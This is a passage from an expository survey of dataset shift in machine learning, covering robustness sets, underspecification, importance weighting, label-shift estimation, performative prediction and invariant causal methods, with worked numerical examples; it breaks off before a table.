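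In tabular data, meaning records with named columns, changes in P(y|x) seem to cause most of the loss in accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that such changes were the main problem in about 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to the many factors that affect the outcome but are missing from the table, which can differ between places. A picture, by contrast, usually contains everything a person needs to label it, so labels stay consistent from one collection to another.

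Some changes in a model's inputs come from faults in the pipeline that prepares the data, rather than from changes in the population. If a column of customer ages suddenly fills with zeros, for example, the cause is probably a software fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of change and reproduces both on old records with known labels. This makes it possible to estimate, without new labels, the model's current accuracy and the gain from repairing the fault. In experiments with real datasets and simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates.

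### Estimating the worst plausible loss in advance

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a model would like to know beforehand how badly it could perform if the data change. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) estimates this from the old data alone, provided that someone can name the parts of the world that might change.

One of their examples is a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order more tests for patients who seem ill, so the order itself is informative, but a new hospital may have a different testing policy. Thams and colleagues describe the new policy by a number δ added to the log-odds of ordering a test, while everything else stays the same. With several possible changes, δ is a list of numbers. The quantity they want is

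max E_δ[ℓ], over all δ in an allowed set Δ,

where E_δ[ℓ] is the model's average loss when the change is δ. The set Δ is the parametric robustness set, and its size has to be limited. Otherwise the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

Why should old data contain any information about a policy that nobody has tried? Take a group of patients who are alike in other respects, and let p be the share who get a test. Let ℓ₁ be the average loss for those with a test and ℓ₀ for those without. The average loss is pℓ₁ + (1 − p)ℓ₀. When δ increases, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the loss changes at the rate

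p(1 − p)(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀),

which is the covariance between the loss and the ordering of a test. The old records are enough to calculate it. For instance, suppose half the patients get a test, and the model errs on 20% of those with a test and 30% of those without. The rate is 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.025. A change of δ = −1, which cuts testing from 50% to 27%, should therefore raise the error rate from 25% to about 27.5%. The exact figure is 27.3%.

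With many possible changes, Thams and colleagues use the approximation

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δ·g + ½ δ′Hδ,

where g is the list of such covariances and H is a matrix of second derivatives, also estimated from old data. Standard algorithms quickly find the δ of a given length that makes this largest.

They tested the method on a network that classifies artificial pictures of faces by gender, and allowed 31 numbers to change, such as the share of older women who are bald. Accuracy was originally 91.2%. Under the worst shifts the method found with the length of δ limited to 2, it averaged 87.4%, close to the predicted 86.3%. In one of these shifts, that share rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much. With the limit raised to 8, accuracy fell by an average of 23 points.

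The alternative is to reweight the old records to resemble each possible new population, then search for the worst one. This took 200 times as long and usually found milder shifts, partly because a few heavily weighted records can make a harmless shift look bad. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes another way to estimate a fixed model's worst-case loss, by finding the subpopulation of a given size on which the model does worst. In the laboratory example, Thams and colleagues found that for any size below 27%, this method again produces the absurd hospital that tests only healthy patients.

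A reassuring result from either approach applies only to the changes that someone thought to include. Parametric robustness sets also require records of whatever changes. They can represent a population with more bald women, but not a new camera that alters how every face looks.

### Equally good models that behave differently

A developer could have ended up with a different model from the same data and setup, as in the two-thermometer example. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently in use.

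In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described the general phenomenon that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Someone who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 available inputs has 142,506 sets of five to choose from, and it would be surprising if one were clearly the best. Breiman was concerned with what we can learn about the world from such models, since they differ in which inputs matter, while D'Amour and colleagues are concerned with how the models behave when conditions change.

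D'Amour and colleagues give an example with only two parameters. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, and only this rate can be estimated from case counts. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. These two versions fit the early weeks equally well, but the standard formulas predict that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined the forecast.

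For large networks nobody can write down all the equally good solutions, so they retrained each model with different seeds and compared the results on stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger one, BiT, from a single set of weights pretrained on about 300 million pictures. These are the average accuracies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

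| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies are almost indistinguishable on ordinary pictures, but the spread between them is up to 24 times as large on distorted ones. More data and a bigger network made BiT far more accurate on every stress test but did not eliminate the spread.

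The table also shows that underspecification explains only part of the loss in accuracy. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 points on average, and choosing the best seed would have recovered only a few of those points, so most of the loss is common to all the runs. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favor the wrong rule, in which every run should have the same defect.

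In language models, the differences between seeds could matter more than any loss of accuracy the models share. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores of the resulting 100 models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. They then tested whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other jobs. The correlation between a model's answers and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This correlation was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on its main task, so a developer could have chosen a model that relied less on gender with almost no loss of accuracy.

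The medical results are similar but rest on fewer runs. Ten networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Another 15 networks predicted kidney injury from the records of US veterans. To test how much these networks depended on hospital routine, D'Amour and colleagues changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more between networks. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

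The same effects occur in models simpler than large networks. Genetic risk scores are usually linear models, and many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that one can stand in for another. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 such scores for eye pressure by choosing different stand-ins. All did about equally well on British people, but their ranking by performance in that group had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people of other backgrounds.

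All these experiments varied little besides the seed or a few similar choices. Optimisers and learning rates also affect which solution training reaches, so the full set of equally good models is probably larger and more varied than these experiments show.

### Learned models as measuring instruments

Scientists increasingly use a model's output as a measurement, for example of temperature or energy, and then draw conclusions from it. If two equally good models would have produced different readings, the conclusion may depend on which one the laboratory happened to train. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a separate requirement for this use, called measurement stability. A measurement is stable if, for any two models m₁ and m₂ that the learning process could legitimately have produced, any observation o and any context c in which the quantity keeps its meaning,

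m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c),

apart from harmless changes of scale such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. The models may use different inputs derived from the same observation. Stability is a property of the whole set of possible models, so no test of a single model can establish it.

Žliobaitė's experiment uses a public dataset of air-quality sensor readings. Two linear regressions each estimate air temperature from four inputs. Both use absolute and relative humidity. Model A also uses readings from sensors for carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, and model B uses readings from sensors for hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide. Both are trained on the earliest 60% of the records and tested on the latest 20%, with the 20% in between left out. By the test period, the relation between sensor readings and temperature may have changed.

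The difference between the two models' readings varies systematically with the true temperature, in both size and direction, which random error would not cause. The usual tests do not distinguish the models. Their squared errors are similar in both periods, their prediction intervals contain the true temperature about as often as they should, and their errors grow in the same way when Žliobaitė adds random noise to the inputs.

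Two thermometers can do equally well on all three checks and still disagree. Suppose one reads a degree too high in cold weather and a degree too low in hot weather, the other does the opposite, and cold and hot days are equally common. Both have a mean squared error of 1, and for both, an interval of one degree either side of the reading always contains the true temperature. Independent noise in the readings would increase both errors equally. But the two readings differ by two degrees every day, and the second thermometer's estimate of how much warmer July is than January would be four degrees higher than the first's.

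Stability depends partly on accuracy, although Žliobaitė describes the two as independent. If two models have root mean square errors of e₁ and e₂ on the same data, their root mean square disagreement on that data cannot exceed e₁ + e₂. Two thermometers must therefore agree closely in conditions where both have been checked and found very accurate. Those checks don't limit how much the thermometers can disagree in new conditions where nobody knows the true temperature, which is often where people want a measurement. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the models could share the same error.

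The experiment shows that instability can happen, but not how common or serious it is. Žliobaitė chose the two sets of sensors to demonstrate it, and some people would call the resulting models two instruments rather than two outcomes of one learning process. The definition doesn't specify how much disagreement is too much. This case also has a remedy that many others lack, because a physical formula gives air temperature from absolute and relative humidity, and both models had those inputs. But the formula is nonlinear, so a linear regression can't represent it, and the extra sensors may partly compensate for the misfit in two different ways.

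### When accuracy on old data predicts accuracy on new data

Recht and colleagues found a linear relationship that seems to contradict much of this. Across dozens of classifiers, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on the new pictures very well, and the classifiers' ranking hardly changed. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a linear trend between accuracy on old and new data for tabular models too. If this trend holds generally, developers can improve their models on the data they have and expect most of the gains to carry over.

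Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different sets of models. The classifiers of Recht and colleagues ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original pictures, a range so wide that it hides variation between seeds. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by only about 0.1 points on the ordinary test, which corresponds to about 0.1 points on new data according to the line fitted to Recht's classifiers. Their spread on pixelated pictures was 2.4 points, so even a much steeper line would leave nearly all of it unexplained. The ordinary test is therefore good for predicting whether ResNet-152 will beat AlexNet in new conditions, but it gives almost no help in choosing between two copies of ResNet-50.

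We also can't infer much about individual predictions from a strong correlation in accuracy. The ResNet-50 copies all got about 26% of the ObjectNet pictures right, yet two of them disagreed on 51% of the full set, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet. This disagreement doesn't matter to someone who only needs the average accuracy, but it does matter to a patient whose diagnosis depends on the seed.

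The correlation between accuracy on the old and new data can fail when P(y|x) changes. Liu and colleagues warn that earlier findings about how algorithms perform may not hold under such changes. In their data, accuracy on the old and new populations moves together only where changes in the inputs dominate. Suppose the true relation changes from y = x to y = 0.5x, and the inputs have mean zero and variance one. A model with a slope of 0.9 has a mean squared error of 0.01 on the old data and 0.16 on the new, while a model with a slope of 0.6 has the reverse. As the slope rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the error falls steadily on the old data used for ordinary testing but rises on the new data the model meets in use.

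D'Amour and colleagues cite a medical case in which training could produce the same reversal. A network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctors' judgement, so the network that is most accurate on such pictures has to use them. But if a clinic runs the network before a doctor has seen the patient, its pictures will have no ink marks.

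## Fitting or choosing parameters that hold in new conditions

A developer who expects the data to change can refit the parameters for the new conditions or look for parameters that work in both the old and new conditions. Refitting is simple with many labelled examples from deployment. Often, though, the developer has only unlabelled inputs from deployment, such as a new clinic's images without diagnoses, and has to rely on the old examples for labels.

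### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the old examples show the right relation between inputs and outputs, but the inputs occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each training example the weight

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x).

Training then minimises the weighted loss (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ). An input that is three times as common in deployment as in training has a weight of 3.

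To see why this works, let R(x) be a model's average loss on inputs of type x. R(x) is the same in training and deployment, because P(y|x) is. With unlimited data, the weighted loss is

Σ p_train(x) × [p_deploy(x)/p_train(x)] × R(x) = Σ p_deploy(x) R(x),

which is the average loss in deployment. This holds for every θ, so the θ with the lowest weighted loss is also the best one for deployment. As Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, point out, the result covers misspecified models too.

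Suppose the true law is y = x², the model is a straight line, and the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in training but between 1 and 2 in deployment. The training density is 1/2 over its range, while the deployment density is 0 below 1 and 1 above it. The weight w, which is the deployment density divided by the training density, is therefore 0 for inputs below 1 and 2 for the others. Weighting changes the fitted slope from 2 to 3, the slope of the best line for deployment. It also reduces the mean squared error in deployment from 0.089 to 0.0056.

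The gain has a price, because half the training examples now count for nothing. A common measure of what is left is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

With 100 examples, of which 50 have a weight of 2, this is 100²/200 = 50. Larger shifts cost far more. If the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its centre moves by d in deployment, the effective sample size is about n × e^(−d²):

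| Shift in the centre | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | about 1 |

At a shift of 3, a few extreme examples carry nearly all the weight, so the fitted parameters depend on which extreme examples the sample happened to contain.

A compromise is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training and λ = 1 gives full weighting, while values in between give more stable parameters than full weighting but add some bias. Sugiyama and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation in which each held-out example's loss is also multiplied by its weight w. They tested this by fitting lines to 150 noisy points on a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and deployment inputs centred on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation, 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation,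 and 0.069 when the best λ was picked in hindsight. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single λ ignores the uncertainty about how strong the correction should be.

Much of the variance in the weights can come from inputs that are unrelated to the output. If a second input, irrelevant to y, shifts by two standard deviations, the correct weights still cut 10,000 examples to an effective 183, with no benefit to the fit. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, therefore first train a network to compress the inputs into a few numbers that predict the output, then compute the weights from only those numbers. Their upper bound on the excess error shrinks as n^(−β/(2β+k)), where k is the number of inputs used for weighting and prediction and β measures how smooth the functions involved are. For β = 2,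 halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data when k = 5 and 2⁵² times as much when k = 100.

The bound assumes that the compressed inputs keep everything relevant to the output. If compression loses some of that information, P(y|x), where x is now the compressed input, may differ between the training and test data, and the weights would then correct for the wrong kind of shift. In tests on six datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy of four variants.

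### Estimating the weights

In practice nobody knows the two densities, and estimating each one separately and dividing is risky because an error in a small denominator becomes a large error in the weight. If the true training density at some point is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.002, the weight is five times too large. Tian adds that two rough densities can have a smooth ratio, which is easier to estimate directly. For example, reported incomes may cluster at round numbers in two surveys while the ratio of their densities changes gradually.

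Kernel mean matching, which Arthur Gretton and co-authors describe in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, chooses weights that make the training inputs resemble the deployment inputs on average. If 80% of the people in the training data are men and 50% of those in deployment are, a weight of 0.625 for men and 2.5 for women makes the averages match. For richer inputs, the method computes a list of features Φ(x) and finds the weights βᵢ that minimise

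‖ (1/n) Σ βᵢΦ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²,

where the x′ⱼ are m deployment inputs. It also keeps every weight between 0 and a cap B, and their average close to 1. With certain infinite lists of features, which a computer can handle through pairwise similarities between inputs, only the true ratio w makes the averages match exactly when data are unlimited.

In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues instead write w(x) as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on deployment inputs. They choose the heights of the bumps to maximise the average of log w(x) over the deployment inputs, while keeping the average of w(x) over the training inputs at 1. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the deployment distribution and the reweighted training distribution. A simpler approach is to train a classifier to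 tell deployment inputs from training inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an input an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

On nine benchmark datasets with artificial shifts and 100 training examples each, the direct method reduced the average error to 0.94 times that of unweighted training. Estimating the two densities separately increased the error to 1.07 times the unweighted level, and the classifier increased it to 1.06 times. Kernel mean matching ranged from 0.98 to 1.20 times, depending on the width chosen for the similarity function. Even the largest reduction was modest, and badly estimated weights are worse than no weights.

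No estimate of the density ratio can correct for deployment inputs that lie outside the range of the training inputs. Suppose we fit a line to y = x², with training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and deployment inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2. The ratio of deployment density to training density is 1/2 at every training input, so all the weights are equal and the fitted slope stays at 1, although the best slope for the deployment inputs is 2.

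### Networks that fit every training example

Weighting training examples matters when a model has to accept errors on some examples to reduce errors on others. A large network can often classify every training example correctly, in which case the weights matter little.

A standard classifier's loss on an example it gets right with confidence is approximately e^(−m), where the margin m is the log-odds it gives to the correct class. Multiplying by a weight w gives

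w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln w. For a weight of 256 that is 5.5. Early in training, when margins are small, a change of 5.5 is considerable. But once the network separates the classes, it can keep lowering the loss by making all its margins larger, and 5.5 hardly matters next to a margin of 500.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this effect in practice. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. At first the weights strongly influenced how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weights had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a test picture, compared with 78% of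 models that differed only in their seed. Each weighted model was a majority vote over nine seeds, which raised their agreement a little, but weighting still changed the predictions surprisingly little.

A penalty on the squared network parameters keeps the margins from growing and restores some of the effect of importance weighting. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same result. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfactory because the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty unrelated to the shift. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues prove that a wide class of methods that reweight examples during training give results close to those of ordinary training when the model is large enough, and that a small penalty doesn't help.

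Another option is to change the loss function. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that importance weights keep their influence if the loss falls as a power of the margin. For a loss of 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight of 2 has the same effect as halving the margin, whether m is 5 or 500.

All this applies to networks that fit their training data perfectly. A language model trained on each text about once still has a substantial loss at the end of training, so its parameters are a compromise between fitting different texts, and the weights given to those texts can affect that compromise.

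### Finding the class frequencies without labels

Byrd and Lipton used the kind of weights that correct a prior probability shift, in which each example of class y gets the weight P_deploy(y)/P_train(y). For the spam filter trained on half spam and used where 10% of messages are spam, the weights would be 0.2 for spam and 1.8 for legitimate mail. Correcting the filter's output odds after training has the same purpose and avoids the problem of the weights' effect fading during training. Both methods require the developer to know the proportion of spam in deployment, here 10%.

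Lipton and colleagues obtain it from the classifier's known error rates. Suppose that on held-out training data the filter flags 90% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages, and that in use it flags 13.5% of all messages. If q is the unknown share of spam, then

0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.135,

which gives q = 0.10. With several classes there is one such equation for each possible answer, and solving them together means inverting the confusion matrix.

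The classifier can be inaccurate as long as it flags the classes at different rates. Here the two rates differ by 0.85, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes q by 1.2 points. With a filter that flags 50% of spam and 45% of legitimate mail, the same error would change q by 20 points.

Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published another method in 2002 that uses the classifier's probabilities. It starts with a guess at q, corrects every message's odds for that guess, and takes the average corrected probability as the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing. This makes fuller use of the scores but requires them to be accurate probabilities, and those from overconfident networks often aren't.

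Both methods also rely on P(x|y) staying the same. If spammers reword their messages so that the filter catches only 60% of them, it will flag 10.5% of messages, and the equation above will give a spam share of 6.5% when the true share is still 10%.

### Coefficients that a policy produced

Weighting and frequency correction adapt a model to one new setting and require data from that setting. In medicine and economics, people often want a model for conditions that do not exist yet, because they intend to use the model to create those conditions.

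In pneumonia research from the 1990s, which Rich Caruana and colleagues revisited in 2015, a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, explain that hospital policy made patients with asthma more likely to go directly to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate. The researchers wanted the model to help decide whom to admit, but using it that way could have led hospitals to send home the patients who most needed treatment.

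Some invented figures show how a policy can set the sign of a coefficient:

| | Death rate in intensive care | Death rate on a ward | Share sent to intensive care | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% | 90% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 4% | 10% | 10% | 9.4% |

A logistic regression on these patients, with asthma as its only input, would give asthma a coefficient of −0.40. If every patient went to a ward, the coefficient would be +0.81. The value of −0.40 is correct for predicting deaths under the old policy, and more records from the same hospital would give about the same value. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that a model that also took intensive care as an input would not depend on the admission policy. A doctor could then use it to estimate the risk without intensive care, which is the relevant figure when a patient arrives.

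Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the coefficients of the large economic models of the time were no guide to the effects of new policies, because they reflected how people had behaved under the old ones. Take a simple economy in which

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

all in per cent. As long as the central bank keeps inflation near 2%, people expect 2%, and an economist who plots the records will find the line 6 − 0.5 × inflation. It seems to promise that raising inflation to 6% will cut unemployment to 3%. That may work for a while, but once people expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5% and the fitted line becomes 8 − 0.5 × inflation. The intercept had contained people's expectations all along.

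Lucas proposed building models from parameters that describe people's preferences and the available technology, which a change of policy should not affect. Modelers have to assume that a given parameter is of this kind. In Lucas's theory, even the 0.5 in this example would change if inflation became more erratic, because people would learn to react to it differently.

### When the model changes its own data

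A deployed model can act like a policy. Juan Perdomo and co-authors gave the name performative prediction in 2020 to cases where a model's predictions influence what it is trying to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. A value θ_s is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about:

θ_s = the θ that minimises the average loss over D(θ_s).

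Suppose a navigation app predicts the journey time on a certain road with a single number, θ minutes. The longer the prediction, the more drivers choose another road, so the actual time averages 30 − 0.5θ minutes. The prediction is stable when it equals this average, so θ = 30 − 0.5θ, which gives 20 minutes. A developer who starts at 10 and keeps retraining on the latest data will get 25, 17.5, 21.25 and about 19.4, with later predictions approaching 20.

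Retraining can fail to converge when the data react more strongly to the parameters. If the average time is 50 − 1.5θ, the stable point is still 20, but retraining from 19 gives 21.5, then 17.75, then 23.4, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and co-authors prove that retraining converges when the data respond weakly enough to the parameters, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

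A stable point also does not always give the lowest error. Suppose that, in the first version of the example, journey times vary less when fewer people use the road, with a variance of 100 − 3θ. At the stable prediction of 20, the mean squared error is 40. A prediction of 20.67 is one minute too long on average, but its mean squared error is 39, because fewer people use the road and journey times vary less. An app tuned for accuracy in this way would reduce its error partly by changing the traffic.

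In the Lucas example, an economist could hope to find stable parameters underlying the fitted line. The 20-minute figure, by contrast, holds only while this app is in use, and would be wrong if drivers switched to a competitor's app or stopped believing this one.

### What makes a pattern safe to carry over

David Corfield, in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, connects dataset shift with a problem in philosophy. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman asked why we expect some patterns to continue and not others. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman's word "grue" means green if first observed before some future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has also been grue, so the same evidence supports the prediction that emeralds first observed after that date will be blue. Goodman used the word "projectable" for properties, such as green, that we are willing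 to extend to new cases.

We cannot tell from the observations which property is projectable, because both fit them perfectly. Goodman answered that words like "green" have a long record of successful use. Corfield puts more weight on knowledge of causes. All the coins in someone's pocket may be silver, but they could add a copper one, whereas the chemistry of emeralds makes them green. Corfield argues that if we think we know what causes an output, we are more willing to trust a prediction when the other inputs change.

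Corfield also describes choosing inputs as a way to remove a shift. If the top left pixel is dark in 80% of training pictures and 20% of deployment pictures, and is unrelated to which digit the picture shows, a developer can drop it to remove that difference. But making the inputs look alike is not enough, because a model that turned every picture into the same blank square would remove all the differences and also everything needed to recognise a digit.

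Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned the link between causes and stability into a statistical test, which they published in 2016 as invariant causal prediction. It needs data from several environments, such as different regions or experiments. A set of inputs V is invariant, in the notation of Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, if

P_e(y|V) = P_e′(y|V) for every pair of environments e and e′.

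The full set of direct causes has this property as long as the environments don't change how those causes produce the output. The test therefore tries every possible set of inputs. For each set, it fits a regression to the data from all environments together and checks whether the residuals have the same average and spread in each environment. It rejects the set if either differs by more than chance would explain. Finally, it reports the inputs common to every set it did not reject.

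Take two regions in which crop yield is rainfall plus random variation with a variance of 1, and the grain delivered to the local mill is the yield plus a recording error. In region A, rainfall and the recording error both have a variance of 1. In region B the variances are 3 and 4. With unlimited data, separate regressions in the two regions give:

| Inputs | Region A | Region B | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
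| None | Yield varies with variance 2 | Yield varies with variance 4 | No |
| Rainfall | Slope 1 | Slope 1 | Yes |
| Deliveries | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.50 | No |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | No |

Only the set containing rainfall alone passes the test, so the method identifies rainfall as a cause. If the test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes with a probability of at least 95%. When it passes, every input the method identifies is a true cause, because the method selects only inputs common to all the sets that pass.

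This guarantee makes the method cautious. If rainfall had varied equally in the two regions, yield would have had the same distribution in both, so the empty set would have survived and the method would have reported no causes. It would also report no causes if the data came from a single environment. Testing every set is slow too, since 30 inputs have over a billion subsets. In the pneumonia case, comparing hospitals would not have revealed the problem if all of them sent asthma patients to intensive care at the same rate. Seeing that the coefficient made no sense as a guide to admission required knowledge of how hospitals work.

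### Invariant risk minimisation

The individual inputs to an image classifier are pixels, and no pixel causes a label. In 2019 Martin Arjovsky and co-authors proposed invariant risk minimisation, in which a network learns its own features and has to find ones whose relation to the output is the same in every training environment. Their practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ (dLₑ(s·f)/ds at s = 1)² ],

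where Lₑ is the loss in environment e and s multiplies the model's output. If the derivative is not zero, the loss in that environment would fall if the outputs were slightly larger or smaller, so the model does not suit that environment as it stands. In the crop example, a model that uses only deliveries would need a slope of 0.67 to satisfy region A and 0.50 to satisfy region B, and so pays a penalty for any slope in between. A model that uses rainfall with a slope of 1 pays none.

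Arjovsky and co-authors tested invariant risk minimisation on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. Its colour did so 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in another, but only 10% in the test. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and got 17% of the test pictures right, compared with 67% for one trained with invariant risk minimisation.

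Elan Rosenfeld and co-authors showed in 2021 that the method can fail even in a simple linear setting unless there are more training environments than unstable features. They also showed that with nonlinear features it can fail badly unless deployment resembles training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes their conclusion that the method does not fundamentally improve on standard training. The method also works poorly when the training environments are too alike. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) simulated such cases and reduced the error in the causal part of the model from 0.68 to 0.43 by changing the penalty, though results varied a lot between runs.

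Large networks cause a similar problem for the penalty as they do for weighting. If a network fits all its training examples perfectly under squared loss, the derivative in the penalty is zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses. The penalty is then the same for a network that relies on colour as for one that relies on shape.

Choosing λ and the other settings is difficult. On held-out pictures from the two training environments, colour predicts the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, so a developer who picks the settings that are most accurate on these pictures will pick ones that rely on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) consider a method of this sort incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

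### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets that each contain several environments, and compared nine methods on them. The baseline was ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled data from all the training environments. When carefully tuned, it did as well as the best specialised methods. One of the datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and one style at a time serves as the test. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compiles results on PACS, with 85.5% for ordinary training, 83.5% for invariant risk minimisation and 86.3% for the best of the older methods. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 result in which ordinary training, with further tuning, beat all recent specialised methods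 on DomainBed.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. It covers 7,402 networks trained under equal conditions. The table gives average accuracy in an unseen environment for ordinary training and two of the eight specialised methods, JAT and MOOSA. JAT trains features to look the same in every environment, and MOOSA adds tasks such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. The last column is for networks trained on data from the test environment.

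| Task | Ordinary training | JAT | MOOSA | Trained on the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in another kitchen | 59.8% | 63.0% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in a motor under other conditions | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in another set of videos | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently best. Their results for training on several environments are slightly more favourable than that suggests. JAT and MOOSA both beat ordinary training in all ten combinations of dataset and input type, by averages of about 2 and 3.5 percentage points. Other methods were erratic, and the one that did best on the kitchen data came last on motor faults. In most cases, the gain is small compared with what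 data from the new environment would bring.

Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt compared models that used only causal inputs with models that used all the inputs, in 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as health and employment. The models that used all the inputs were more accurate in new environments in every task.

Zuo and Wang explain how this can happen when some causes are missing from the data. In their example, the output is y = c₁ + c₂ + noise, but c₁ is unobserved. A third quantity, x = c₁ − c₂ + noise, is not a cause of y but carries information about c₁. One might think of c₁ as a patient's hidden condition and x as a laboratory test. All the causes and noise terms have a variance of 1. The best model with c₂ alone is y = c₂, and the best one with both inputs is y = 1.5c₂ + 0.5x. If these coefficients stay fixed, the mean squared errors are:

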